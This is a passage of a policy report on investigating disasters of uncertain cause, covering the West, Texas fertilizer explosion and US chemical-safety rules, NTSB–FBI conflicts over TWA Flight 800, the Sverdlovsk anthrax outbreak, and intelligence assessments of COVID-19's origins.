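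EPA had considered listing reactive chemicals in the early 1990s but decided it lacked a technical basis for estimating their effects on neighbours. It listed high explosives in 1994 and removed them four years later after settling a lawsuit by explosives makers. In 2002 the Chemical Safety Board recommended that EPA cover reactive chemicals, but EPA did not. The Clean Air Act also gives owners a general duty to handle extremely hazardous substances safely, even if EPA has not listed them. The Board thinks EPA could probably have enforced that duty against West, but EPA did not.

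Local emergency planning depends on a separate law, the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986. The law requires companies to report large stocks of hazardous chemicals to the state, a local planning committee and the fire department. This applied to West's two main hazards, ammonia and ammonium nitrate. But the law requires an emergency plan only for sites with "extremely hazardous" substances, which include ammonia but not ammonium nitrate.

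McLennan County should therefore have included West in its plan because of the ammonia, but the plan's hazardous materials section did not mention the company. In more than 21 years, the company never appeared on the attendance roster of the county's planning committee. Two months before the explosion, the company burned pallets and brush without warning the nearby school, which evacuated its pupils for about half an hour.

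### The report Homeland Security never received

Congress authorised the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) after the attacks of September 2001, and the Department of Homeland Security introduced them in 2007. Companies had to report if they held any of 322 chemicals above set amounts. The department then decided which sites were high-risk, and those sites had to assess their weaknesses and write a security plan.

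The list included ammonium nitrate because terrorists can make bombs from it, as in Oklahoma City in 1995. According to the Chemical Safety Board, West had about 60 times the 2,000-pound reporting threshold. The company had not reported the stock, and Homeland Security learned of it only from the explosion. The company filed its report afterwards, and the department did not penalise it.

The Chemical Safety Board suggests that a CFATS inspector might have noticed the poor storage and involved the local emergency services. This is possible, but the inspector's main concern would have been theft, and measures against theft, such as a better lock, would not have made the wooden bins less likely to burn.

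Several public bodies had some of the information that Homeland Security lacked. The company had told the Texas health department that it held up to 270 tons of ammonium nitrate in 2012. By most accounts the county committee received the same report, but it is less clear whether the fire department did.

| Body | Had a report of the ammonia | Had a report of the ammonium nitrate |
|---|---|---|
| EPA | Yes | No |
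| Texas health department | Yes | Yes |
| County planning committee | Yes | Yes, by most accounts |
| Homeland Security | No | No |

There is no sign that anyone compared these records before the explosion. Even EPA's list could have helped, because CFATS covered ammonia too. Homeland Security could have checked that list against its own and found a company that had reported a large stock of ammonia to EPA but nothing to the department.

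### Accident or arson

The Chemical Safety Board did not determine how the fire started. Its January 2016 report gives three possibilities that law enforcement was still considering: faulty wiring, a short circuit in an electric golf cart, and arson.

On 11 May 2016 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which investigates arson and bombings, announced that someone had set the fire deliberately. It said its investigators had ruled out all plausible accidental and natural causes and that laboratory tests supported their conclusion. It offered a reward of up to $50,000 for information leading to an arrest.

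An argument by elimination is weak if it overlooks possible causes. Since 2011, the main American guide for fire investigators has warned against calling a fire deliberate just because nobody can find an accidental cause. The explosion also destroyed much of the building where the fire began. ATF says its tests provided positive support for its finding that the fire was deliberate, but it has not made all of its evidence public. Prosecutors do not appear to have charged anyone with starting the fire, so no court has tested the finding.

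The two agencies disagree less than it might seem, because the Chemical Safety Board did not rule out arson and focused on why a fire in a shed became an explosion that destroyed part of a town. If ATF is right, someone set the fire deliberately but may not have intended to kill anyone or known that the fertilizer could explode.

### The arson finding and EPA's rules

Meanwhile, EPA had been strengthening its Risk Management Program, partly in response to West. In January 2017, in the last days of the Obama administration, it published a rule requiring independent audits after accidents and deeper investigations of their causes. The rule also required some industries to consider safer technology and gave the public more access to information.

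Industry groups objected that ATF had announced its finding two days before the deadline for comments on the draft rule. They argued that West was prominent in the case for the rule, and that they had not had a fair chance to discuss what the finding meant for the rule. EPA's new leadership accepted the timing as a reason to reconsider, then delayed the rule until February 2019. A federal appeals court overturned the delay in August 2018.

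In December 2019 EPA withdrew most of the new accident-prevention requirements. The arson finding had helped to reopen the decision, but by then EPA relied more on costs, consistency with OSHA's rules and security concerns.

The finding is a weak reason to withdraw safety requirements. A fire of the same size in the same place would have heated and contaminated the ammonium nitrate no matter who lit it. Safety News Alert's *Multiple failures including by regulators led to explosion that claimed 15 lives* reports the Chemical Safety Board's view that, however the fire started, several factors contributed to its spread and the explosion, including the combustible material stored near the pile.

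Suppose 100 fires start in buildings like West's, half by accident and half by arson, and one in ten leads to an explosion. If better wiring prevented 30 of the accidental fires, it would prevent three explosions. Concrete bins and sprinklers that cut the chance of an explosion from one in ten to one in 50 would prevent eight. If arsonists had started all 100 fires, the better wiring would prevent no explosions, but the bins and sprinklers would still prevent eight. An arsonist who wanted an explosion might turn off the sprinklers, but could do little about the concrete bins.

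If ATF is right, regulators have a reason to add security measures such as fences, alarms and lighting. Thieves had broken into the plant several times in earlier years, some of them looking for ammonia to make methamphetamine.

EPA could have made a better argument, which was that the 2017 rule did not add ammonium nitrate to the list of regulated chemicals and so would not have made West plan for the material that exploded. The disaster was therefore weak evidence for the rule, whether arson or a golf cart caused it. But EPA had also relied on about 1,500 accidents that covered plants had reported over ten years, and the finding about West did not affect that evidence.

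### Telling the neighbours

The people who watched the fire from the high school did not know how dangerous it was. The Chemical Safety Board concluded that an immediate evacuation would probably have reduced deaths and injuries. But the information residents need to know when to leave could also help a thief find explosives.

This dispute began before the explosion. Since 2000, people have been able to read companies' worst-case accident estimates in federal reading rooms, but they may not photocopy them and can see only a limited number each month. The restrictions are meant to stop anyone from compiling a national list of targets.

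In 2014 the Texas attorney general, Greg Abbott, ruled that the state could withhold its records of dangerous chemicals under a homeland security law. He said residents could still ask the companies, which had to answer within ten days. When reporters asked, some companies refused. Residents also had to know which companies to ask.

EPA has repeatedly changed its disclosure rules. Its 2017 rule required plants to give the public information about their chemicals and past accidents on request. EPA removed this requirement in 2019, citing security, then restored it in 2024 for people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of a plant. In April 2025, under the second Trump administration, EPA took down a website where the public could search for regulated plants.

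As with other conflicts between openness and secrecy, much depends on how detailed the disclosed information is. Neighbours need to know the name of the chemical, the warning signal and how far to evacuate, but not which door is unlocked or exactly how much is in each bin. Keeping the presence of a fertilizer store secret offers little protection, since the farmers who shop there know about it.

Disclosure also does little good if nobody acts on it. If the county committee had the company's report, it had enough information to write an evacuation plan for West. Firefighters have the strongest claim to this information because they must decide within minutes whether to fight a fire or leave. West's volunteers had never planned or trained for a fire at the plant.

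The same problem could arise elsewhere. The Texas Tribune's *Report Texas Hasn't Done Enough West Explosion* (2016) reports that 83% of the 40 Texas sites storing this kind of fertilizer were within a quarter mile of a home.

### What changed after Executive Order 13650

On 1 August 2013 President Obama signed Executive Order 13650, "Improving Chemical Facility Safety and Security". The order directed Homeland Security, EPA and the Department of Labor, which includes OSHA, to coordinate their work, share data and review their rules. The agencies issued joint advice on storing ammonium nitrate, and OSHA explained to its inspectors how the explosives standard applied to fertilizer.

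An executive order cannot change a law, and agencies still have to follow the usual rulemaking procedures. In July 2015 OSHA narrowed its definition of a retailer so that businesses like West would have to follow the process safety standard for their ammonia. According to the fertilizer industry, the change would have covered more than 3,800 additional sites. A federal appeals court overturned it in September 2016 because OSHA had not first asked for public comment.

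The U.S. Chemical Safety Board wanted both OSHA and EPA to regulate ammonium nitrate more strictly, but it cannot force them to. Its archived case page, *West Fertilizer Explosion and Fire*, shows all 19 of its recommendations still open in January 2017, a year after the report. Texas, however, moved chemical reporting from its health department to its environmental agency in 2015 and gave fire marshals more authority over ammonium nitrate storage.

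EPA published another rule in March 2024. It restored many of the 2017 requirements and went further, for example by making plants consider natural hazards and power failures. It again left ammonium nitrate off the list. Companies had until 2027 to meet most of the new requirements.

EPA announced in March 2025 that it would reconsider this rule, according to Trinity Consultants' *EPA Proposes Update to Risk Management Program (RMP) Rule* (2026). On 24 February 2026, EPA published *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), which proposes changes to the provisions on safer technology, independent audits, plant siting and the information available to the public, among others. EPA calls this a "common sense approach". It later extended the comment deadline from 10 April to 11 May.

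In August 2026 the law firm Spencer Fane expected EPA to issue a final rule later that year. Its *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) says EPA's proposal would rescind several of the most significant 2024 changes and bring the agency's programme closer to OSHA's process safety standard. That would reduce duplication for companies that have to follow both. It would not close the gap at West, because neither agency's list included the chemical that exploded there.

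The repeated reversals can also delay compliance. *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026), from the law firm Sidley, notes that many provisions of the 2017 rule never took effect and that every new version has led to lawsuits. A company that expects the next administration to withdraw a requirement has good reason to wait before paying for new equipment.

### The lapse of the anti-terrorism standards

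CFATS was a temporary programme that Congress had to keep renewing. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 for a two-year extension, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate (Axios, *So long CFATS for now*, 2023). The programme's authority expired on 28 July. Four months later, Kelly Murray, who led chemical security at Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), wrote that for the first time in 15 years the country had no regulatory programme for chemical security (Murray, *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty*).

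Homeland Security can therefore no longer require a company like West to report its ammonium nitrate. It also cannot inspect plants under CFATS or order them to fix weaknesses. When the programme ended, it covered about 3,200 high-risk sites out of roughly 45,000 that made, used or stored hazardous chemicals. The covered sites now decide for themselves how much security they need.

A separate 2007 law required the department to register people who buy and sell ammonium nitrate, but the department never completed the necessary rules. Chemical Facility Security News' *Reader Comment FY 2026 CISA Budget* (2026) quotes a budget document that lists $40 million and 178 posts against CFATS, citing both the end of the programme and the delay to the ammonium nitrate rules.

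CISA still offers voluntary help, but with far fewer people. *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that CISA's active staff for chemical security fell from 214 to 52 in a year. CISA has stopped most of its voluntary visits to assess sites. Companies told GAO that they no longer knew whom to call.

Company representatives and CISA officials considered the loss of staff vetting the most serious effect. Under CFATS, the government compared the names of workers and unescorted visitors with its terrorist watchlist, which companies cannot see. It vetted about 500,000 people and found 13 on the list. The checks cost about $500,000 a year for roughly eight years, or around $300,000 per match. Being on a watchlist does not prove someone is planning an attack, and GAO does not say what happened to the 13. But the cost is small compared with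 the damage an insider could do at a large chemical plant.

GAO recommended that CISA set up voluntary vetting and ask Congress for any new authority it needed. The Department of Homeland Security rejected the recommendation, partly because it saw legal and practical difficulties in running such checks without a regulatory programme.

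## Deciding who leads when the cause is unknown

Emergency workers have to act before anyone knows whether an event was an accident or an attack. At West, the firefighters had about 20 minutes to act, while the ATF took three years to announce its finding of arson. The IAEA's advisory groups accept that the cause of a nuclear emergency may be unclear at first, so they want operators, emergency services and police to agree on procedures in advance and practise them. The first steps are often the same either way, because people near a leak need to get away from it whatever caused it. Deciding who should run the investigation is harder, because safety investigators and the police want different things from the same wreckage and witnesses.

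### Two inquiries into one event

Safety investigators want to prevent the next accident. They need witnesses to admit mistakes, and they want to publish a defect quickly because other aircraft or plants may share it. Criminal investigators want to identify a culprit and prove the case in court. They have to show who handled each piece of evidence, and they often keep their findings secret so that a suspect cannot destroy evidence or invent a story to fit it.

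Suppose a mechanic remembers that he left a bolt loose on a plane that has just crashed. If he tells safety investigators the same day, the airline can check the other planes he worked on. But if he expects the police to read his statement, a lawyer will probably advise him to say nothing. A safety engineer might also want to cut the bolt open to look for cracks, while a prosecutor would want it kept intact until the defence's expert has seen it.

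Prosecutors are sometimes more open than safety investigators. Two days after the Germanwings crash of 2015, a French prosecutor announced that the co-pilot had apparently crashed the plane on purpose. The safety investigators published their final report almost a year later.

### The rule against blame in Annex 13

Most countries follow the rules on air crashes in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains these rules. SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations* (2022) quotes the central one, that the "sole objective" of an investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents, not to apportion "blame or liability".

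This does not protect anyone from prosecution. ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) explains that any proceedings to assign blame must be separate from the safety investigation. Annex 13 also restricts the release of witness statements and cockpit recordings for purposes other than the investigation, though a country's designated authority can allow their release if the benefit outweighs the likely harm to future investigations.

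The country where a plane crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the plane can take part. According to ICAO, the lead country should publish its final report within 12 months if possible. Otherwise, it must report its progress publicly on each anniversary of the crash.

If investigators suspect sabotage or another attack, Annex 13 requires them to inform the aviation security authorities immediately. It leaves each country to decide which inquiry has priority.

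### When the FBI takes over

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air crashes and some other transport accidents. It is independent of the agencies that regulate transport and cannot prosecute anyone. The U.S. Code gives it priority over other federal investigators in most cases, but has separate rules for suspected crimes.

| Situation | Who has priority | Role of the other agencies |
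|---|---|---|
| Nobody has reported a suspected crime | NTSB | They can take part, but not in deciding the probable cause |
| A federal law enforcement agency tells the NTSB that it suspects an intentional crime | NTSB | The agency and the NTSB work together to preserve the evidence |
| The Attorney General, after consulting the NTSB's chairman, finds that circumstances "reasonably indicate" a possible intentional crime | FBI | The NTSB can continue its own investigation |

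The Attorney General can give the FBI the lead once there are reasonable signs that someone *may* have caused the crash intentionally, even without proof. Criminal negligence is not enough, so if an airline recklessly skipped its inspections, the NTSB would keep priority even if prosecutors brought charges.

The FBI led the investigation of the four hijackings of September 2001, while the NTSB gave technical help and did not determine a probable cause.

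Congress enacted the rules in the second and third rows of the table in November 2000. Before then, the law gave the NTSB priority with no exception for suspected crimes, but the FBI still took charge of one of the largest crash investigations in American history.

### The explosion of TWA Flight 800

On 17 July 1996, TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off Long Island shortly after leaving New York for Paris. All 230 people on board died, and most of the wreckage sank.

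The FBI had good reasons to suspect an attack. Schiliro (1999), then head of the FBI's New York office, told the Senate in *FBI Laboratory Support in TWA 800* that the crew sent no distress call and that many witnesses saw objects like flares in the sky. Military analysts thought many of these descriptions fitted a shoulder-launched missile. When the plane crashed, Ramzi Yousef was on trial in New York for plotting to blow up 12 American airliners. Schiliro argued that even a 10% chance of a crime would have justified an aggressive investigation, because a terrorist with a missile might still have been free.

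That was a good argument for a criminal inquiry alongside the NTSB's, but not for putting the FBI in control of both. FBI officials nevertheless decided what information the NTSB received and when, according to GAO's *FBI* (1999). The NTSB's chairman, James Hall, blamed this partly on the strong personality of James Kallstrom, who led the FBI's inquiry, and the weaker personalities of the NTSB officials at the scene.

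Investigators brought more than a million pieces of wreckage and other items to a hangar, where the methods of the FBI and the NTSB clashed. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Administrative Oversight of the Investigation of TWA Flight 800* (2000) records testimony from Michael Marx, who ran the NTSB's materials laboratory. He said the FBI initially banned other investigators' cameras from the hangar and insisted on developing all the film itself. Marx never received some of the photographs he had requested.

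The FBI also damaged evidence that it would have needed for a trial. Henry Hughes, an NTSB investigator, testified that a refrigerated truck holding the victims' clothing ran out of fuel and the clothes went mouldy. He also saw an FBI agent hammering a piece of wreckage flat. Hughes believed that 28 of about 32 FBI evidence teams had little or no forensic training. But Schiliro said the FBI had kept the best records it could for so much material, and he attributed some of the disagreements to the agencies' different methods.

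The hearing was hardly neutral, because its chairman, Senator Charles Grassley, was a long-standing critic of the FBI. But Marx and Hughes testified under oath and had seen many of these problems themselves. Hughes's figure for the evidence teams is less reliable, because he was repeating what he had heard.

### A warning that stayed with the FBI

Marx at first considered a bomb or missile a reasonable theory. By late autumn 1996 he no longer did, because none of the recovered wreckage showed that kind of damage. FBI investigators wanted more tests, partly because the government had no data on what a missile would do to a 747. Chemists had found traces of explosives on some pieces, but these might have been left when the plane carried troops during the 1991 Gulf War or when, according to the FBI, police trained a sniffer dog on board a few weeks before the crash.

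In January 1997 ATF fire investigators concluded that a mechanical failure in the centre fuel tank had probably caused the explosion. They wanted the NTSB to have their report because other 747s might be at risk. Kallstrom first refused to accept it, then took it but asked that the NTSB not receive a copy. According to Grassley, the FBI feared that defence lawyers could use the report in any trial. A senior ATF manager wrote at the time that the FBI was "risking hundreds of lives" (Los Angeles Times' *FBI Accused of Risking Safety in TWA 800 Case*).

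Schiliro told the Senate that Kallstrom had forwarded the report in March 1997, and produced a covering letter as evidence. But the letter was unsigned, and the NTSB had no record of receiving it. Schiliro and Kallstrom later admitted to GAO that the report might never have been sent, though they thought this unlikely.

By withholding the ATF report, the FBI deprived the NTSB of useful support. The NTSB had an unofficial copy but could not cite it in public, so it could not use the report to press the aviation regulator for faster action. The danger itself was already known, because the NTSB had recommended changes to fuel tanks in December 1996.

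The FBI had a more reasonable concern about the NTSB's "party system", in which the airline, the manufacturer and others supply experts to an investigation. FBI agents were also considering whether someone had deliberately broken rules on maintenance or aircraft parts, so sharing everything with the NTSB could have given information to a suspect's colleagues or employer.

### The end of the criminal case

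The FBI conducted more than 7,000 interviews over 16 months. In November 1997 it announced that it had found no evidence of a crime (Los Angeles Times' *FBI Ends Probe of TWA Flight 800 Crash* (1997)). The NTSB then had sole responsibility for the investigation, which it completed in August 2000.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was an explosion of fuel vapour and air in the centre wing tank. It could not establish with certainty what had ignited the mixture, but thought the most likely source was a short circuit outside the tank that sent excess voltage in through the fuel gauge wiring. It also found that the plane's wiring was in typical condition for its age and that, until recently, wiring had received too little attention. These findings applied to many other planes, whereas a finding of sabotage might have applied only to this one.

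Some people still believed a missile was the cause. In 2013, a group petitioned the NTSB to reconsider, citing new radar analysis and witness summaries. The NTSB assigned new investigators, who found that the radar analysis was flawed and that there was no physical evidence of a missile, according to AVweb's *NTSB*.

The law of 2000 would have made the FBI's position clearer, but it might not have prevented the dispute. The witness accounts and the missile analysts' opinion could well have met the "reasonably indicate" test within days, giving the FBI formal priority. The law's section on priority does not set out how the lead returns to the NTSB if suspicion fades, as Marx thought it should have by late 1996. It does require the agencies to exchange appropriate information promptly, which would have been a good reason to give the NTSB the ATF's report.

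### Sverdlovsk and the tainted meat

At least 66 people died in an anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, in April and May 1979. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals. American agencies suspected that spores had escaped from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in the city. Weapons work there would have violated the Biological Weapons Convention, so an honest accident report could have exposed the government's wrongdoing.

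The KGB, the Soviet security service, confiscated hospital and public health records. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented the meat explanation in the United States. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and some colleagues found it plausible but wanted more evidence. They could not study the outbreak on site until 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, identified patients from gravestones, hospital lists, pathologists' notes and a list of the dead that the Russian government had used to compensate families. They then asked relatives and survivors where the patients had been in early April. Of the 66 patients they could place on a map, 57 had probably spent their days in a narrow zone about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Another three lived in the zone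 but worked elsewhere.

The movements of five men who lived and worked outside this zone helped to establish the date. They had attended daytime military classes at an army base inside it, starting on Monday 2 April. Airport weather records showed that the wind blew along the zone for most of that Monday, but rarely in that direction during the rest of April. The first patients fell ill on Wednesday 4 April. Sheep and cattle also died in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

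Tainted meat would not explain why the cases occurred along the path of the wind. Meselson (1993) reported in *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* that autopsies also indicated that the victims had breathed in the spores.

One objection was that a leak from Compound 19 should have infected many more people close to it than further away. Meselson and colleagues answered that a cloud widens as it drifts. They calculated that between 0.3 and 3 kilometres from the source, the dose along the centre of the cloud fell by a factor of 40, but the total dose across its width fell by a factor of only four. Further away, the cloud therefore exposed more people to a smaller dose.

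The map showed where and when the spores escaped, but not why. Medical Xpress (2016) attributes the release to a faulty filter, an explanation associated with Ken Alibek, a former Soviet scientist. The map alone does not rule out a deliberate release, but one is hard to believe because the wind was blowing towards an army base and the victims included residents of Compound 19.

The false explanation probably led to more deaths. Officials confiscated uninspected meat and warned people about sick animals. They also gave antibiotics to patients' households and began vaccinations in mid-April. But the most common incubation period was nine or ten days, so if the military had reported the leak immediately, doctors could have given antibiotics to people throughout the zone before most victims fell ill.

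### A procedure for the provisional lead

These cases suggest four steps for an event whose cause is unknown. Governments should agree on the details beforehand, since agencies are likely to argue over control once an investigation begins.

1. **Protect people first.** Responders should choose measures that work for every plausible cause. At Sverdlovsk, that would have meant antibiotics for people downwind as well as checks on meat. If either inquiry finds a danger that might recur, it should warn those at risk even if the warning could complicate a prosecution.

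2. **Preserve evidence for both inquiries.** Apart from rescue work, nobody should move or alter anything before someone has photographed and labelled it. Both agencies should have copies of the photographs and test results, with limits on what they pass to companies under suspicion. Interviewers should tell witnesses who will be able to use their statements.

3. **Name a provisional lead.** This should normally be the safety agency, because an undiscovered defect may threaten other people and the police can look for suspects in parallel. An organisation that may have caused the event should not lead. It may have to supply experts, but others should check their work, since the scientist whom the FBI later blamed for the anthrax letters had helped to examine them.

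4. **State in advance what finding transfers the lead.** A named official outside both agencies could transfer it to the police on finding specific evidence of intent, such as bomb damage or a credible confession. Traces of explosives with a possible innocent source would not be enough. The official should review the decision at fixed intervals, perhaps every 60 days, and return the lead to the safety agency if the evidence no longer supports a crime.

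## Investigating a possible laboratory accident behind COVID-19

The first known cluster of COVID-19 cases appeared in Wuhan, China, in December 2019. The virus, SARS-CoV-2, may have reached people from an infected animal or through an accident in research on similar viruses. Nobody would have intended harm in either case, so the dispute is about safety rather than security. Yet the best-known official inquiries came from intelligence agencies, which mainly study the plans of foreign governments and armed groups.

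### Why a biosafety question went to intelligence agencies

After a laboratory accident, a national regulator can normally enter the building, read the records and question the staff. In Wuhan only the Chinese government could do this. In early 2020 it investigated the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a large centre for research on bat coronaviruses, but it has not published enough for outsiders to check its findings.

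A team organised by the World Health Organization visited Wuhan in January and February 2021 and worked with Chinese scientists. The team spent only a few hours at the Wuhan Institute of Virology and received summaries of the earliest cases instead of the full data. In their joint report, the team and the Chinese scientists called a laboratory incident "extremely unlikely", but WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said the team had not examined the possibility thoroughly enough. In July 2021 China rejected his plan for a second phase, which would have included audits of laboratories.

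No international body could force China to allow an investigation. The United Nations secretary-general can send experts to investigate an alleged biological attack, but only with the host country's permission, and cannot use this arrangement for laboratory accidents. A state can complain to the Security Council that another has broken the Biological Weapons Convention, but China has a veto there. National rules on which agency leads an investigation, such as those for American air crashes, do not apply abroad.

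In May 2021 President Biden gave the US intelligence agencies 90 days to review the evidence. The agencies could use intercepted messages, informants and satellite images without asking China. FDD (2021), a Washington policy institute, complained that the administration still had no plan to compel Beijing's cooperation.

### What the American agencies concluded

The US Intelligence Community's *Updated Assessment on COVID-19 Origins* covers information up to August 2021. The agencies agreed that China had not developed the virus as a weapon and that its officials probably did not know of the virus before the outbreak. They considered both a natural origin and a "laboratory-associated incident" plausible but disagreed on which was more likely.

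Two years later, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, published a report on the Wuhan institute, as Congress had required. ODNI (2023) named some of the agencies behind the competing views but gave no confidence levels. The FBI had held its view with moderate confidence, and newspapers had reported that the Energy Department held its view with low confidence. The CIA announced a change of position in January 2025.

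| View of the first human infection | August 2021 | June 2023 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural origin more likely | National Intelligence Council and four agencies, low confidence | The council and four agencies | No change announced |
| Laboratory-associated incident more likely | One agency (the FBI), moderate confidence | FBI and Energy Department | FBI, Energy Department and CIA (low confidence) |
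| Undecided | Three agencies | CIA and one other | One agency |

The agencies drew on much of the same reporting and scientific literature, so their nine findings are not independent. ODNI attributes their differences mainly to how they weigh the reporting, the literature and the gaps in each. The FBI and the Energy Department favoured a laboratory origin for different reasons.

US intelligence agencies became less certain that the virus had not been genetically engineered. In ODNI's *Intelligence Community Statement on Origins of COVID-19, April 30, 2020* (2020), they endorsed a "wide scientific consensus" that nobody had made or genetically modified it. By August 2021, most agencies held this view with only low confidence, and two thought there was too little evidence to judge. One reason was that some genetic engineering methods leave no trace, as a student at the Wuhan institute had shown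 in a 2017 dissertation on similar viruses.

The agencies' definition of a laboratory-associated incident also covers much more than a leak from a building. It would include a researcher catching the virus from a bat while collecting samples, even if the virus never entered a laboratory, and a technician being infected by a virus that colleagues had altered. Better protective equipment in the field would help prevent the first accident, while better containment or a decision not to do the experiment would help prevent the second.

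### What the agencies knew about the Wuhan institute

The agencies had no sign that, before the pandemic, the institute had held SARS-CoV-2 or a virus close enough to be its direct source, and no direct evidence of a particular accident there. The institute's best-known related virus, RaTG13, is 96.2% similar to SARS-CoV-2, and another group's virus, BANAL-52, is 96.8% similar. In a genome of about 30,000 letters, they differ from SARS-CoV-2 at roughly 1,140 and 960 positions. The agencies would expect a direct source to be more than 99% similar, with fewer than 300 differences.

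Investigators found poor practice at the institute. As of January 2019, its researchers were doing experiments on SARS-like coronaviruses at biosafety level 2, although they had known since 2017 that such viruses could infect human cells directly. An inspection in 2020 also found ageing equipment and a need for better ventilation, but it took place during the institute's emergency work on COVID-19, so it is weak evidence of conditions in 2019.

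Several of the institute's researchers fell ill in autumn 2019. The agencies concluded that these illnesses neither supported nor refuted either explanation, though many people have treated them as strong evidence of a leak. ODNI reports that some of the researchers' symptoms fitted COVID-19, but others fitted colds or allergies, and some of the researchers had confirmed cases of unrelated illnesses.

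ODNI's 2023 report covers only the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Wuhan's disease control centre, which also had a laboratory, moved to a new building near the Huanan seafood market in early December 2019. A full accident inquiry would also have to examine that move.

### What "low confidence" means

In American intelligence reports, a confidence level describes the evidence behind a judgement, not the probability that the judgement is true. Low confidence generally means that the information is fragmentary, poorly corroborated or from doubtful sources. Moderate confidence means that the information is plausible and credibly sourced but not good enough for a firm conclusion.

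Suppose two analysts each think there is a 60% chance that a shipment came through a particular port. One has records of 1,000 similar shipments, 600 of which used that port. The other has a rumour from a single informant. The first analyst should have much more confidence in that probability, while the second may have to change it completely when a better source appears.

The agencies with "low confidence" in a natural origin therefore think it is the more likely explanation, but on weak evidence. The CIA's low confidence in a research-related origin likewise means that it thinks such an origin is more likely, also on weak evidence.

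The wording of the 2021 assessment made confusion more likely. Under American analytic standards, agencies should not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, but the assessment did so repeatedly, as in its judgment "with low confidence" that an animal infection was "most likely". In emails that ODNI (2026) released, an official who briefed the House intelligence committee in September 2021 wrote that nobody seemed to understand the term, even after he had explained it several times. Members of both parties were also surprised that the FBI disagreed with other agencies, and more than one asked whether it had withheld information from them.

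### The CIA's change of view and the German estimate

On 25 January 2025 the CIA said, with low confidence, that it now considered a research-related origin more likely than a natural one, though both remained plausible. Officials told reporters that the change came from reexamining existing evidence rather than from new intelligence. Analysts had done the work under the previous director, William Burns, but his successor, John Ratcliffe, who had long favoured a laboratory origin, released it within days of taking office. If the agency moved from indecision to this conclusion without important new evidence, the two positions cannot have been far apart.

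In March 2025 the German newspapers *Die Zeit* and *Süddeutsche Zeitung* disclosed that Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, had in 2020 estimated the probability of a laboratory origin at 80% to 95%. The newspapers said the BND had used public data and material obtained from Chinese research institutions, including evidence of risky experiments and breaches of laboratory safety rules. The chancellor's office kept the estimate secret and later asked outside scientists to examine it.

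The German figure is a probability, while the American judgements are mainly statements about the evidence, so the German figure is not necessarily firmer, even though it sounds much firmer. An intelligence service could, without contradiction, report a 90% probability with low confidence. The German government does not appear to have published the underlying material, so outsiders cannot tell whether the BND had better evidence or drew a bolder conclusion from similar evidence.

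Politicians have been less cautious. In December 2024 a Republican-led House subcommittee concluded in a 520-page report that the virus most likely came from a laboratory. The day after its release, an American intelligence official asked colleagues in an email whether Congress knew "about the Germans". The official did not explain the question in the email, but Germany's BND had reportedly shared its estimate with the CIA that autumn. In April 2025 the White House replaced a government COVID-19 website with a page presenting a laboratory leak as the true origin. That same month, the Chinese government published a paper denying a leak in Wuhan and calling for investigations in the United States.

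### What the WHO advisory group could not obtain

A scientific advisory group that WHO set up in 2021 reported in June 2025 that most of the available evidence supported the virus having spread to people from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. The group could not investigate or exclude a laboratory accident.

WHO had asked China for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, more detail on the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and information on the work and safety conditions at the city's laboratories. China did not provide them. Tedros said all explanations had to remain open. The report was not unanimous, as one of the group's 27 members resigned shortly before publication and three others asked for their names to be removed.

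The group could not test the case for a laboratory leak because it lacked the laboratories' records. It also lacked the animal records it needed to identify a species or farm that would have confirmed the probable natural origin.

### The documents released by Tulsi Gabbard

On 18 June 2026, shortly before leaving office, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard released a large set of documents. Her office (ODNI) announced them under the title *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*. Anthony Fauci headed the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, part of the NIH, until 2022. According to the announcement, the documents exposed his role in "influencing and manipulating" intelligence assessments and showed that he had lied to Congress in 2024. Even so, ODNI's *Press Releases 2026* (2026) describes the alleged leak as unintentional.

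Most of the 67 entries in ODNI's *Document Index* (2026) are emails. Some of the others had been public for years, including a press release from Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s campaign group and published scientific papers. In one 2016 paper, scientists at the Wuhan institute used yeast to join pieces of viral DNA into a strand of about 31,000 letters. That is roughly the length of a coronavirus genome, but the DNA came from a virus that infects freshwater bacteria.

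The most important item is a May 2020 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an Energy Department laboratory in California. WTOP News' *Por qué los documentos sobre el covid-19 que divulgó Tulsi Gabbard* (2026), a fact-check, describes the released version as heavily censored. Livermore's analysts concluded that "all the necessary conditions" for an accidental release of a modified virus existed at the Wuhan institute in mid to late 2019. They gave equal weight to the alternative that an unmodified virus either spread naturally or leaked. In 2023 an unnamed official wrote in an email that the analysis did not support the report's claim about the necessary conditions.

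U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group that has long pressed for such records, likewise explains in *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe* that Livermore based its argument on the institute's capabilities and research. It adds that the release came two days after a deadline set by law for declassifying information on the pandemic's origins, though ODNI did not cite that law.

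The emails show that Fauci offered the agencies advice. At a briefing in June 2021, he asked what the sick researchers' medical records showed and recommended a paper that he thought clearly pointed to a natural origin. In July he suggested scientists to consult. One intelligence official asked whether the agencies should take such suggestions from a policymaker, given the strong views on the subject. Another replied that Fauci was an expert in the field.

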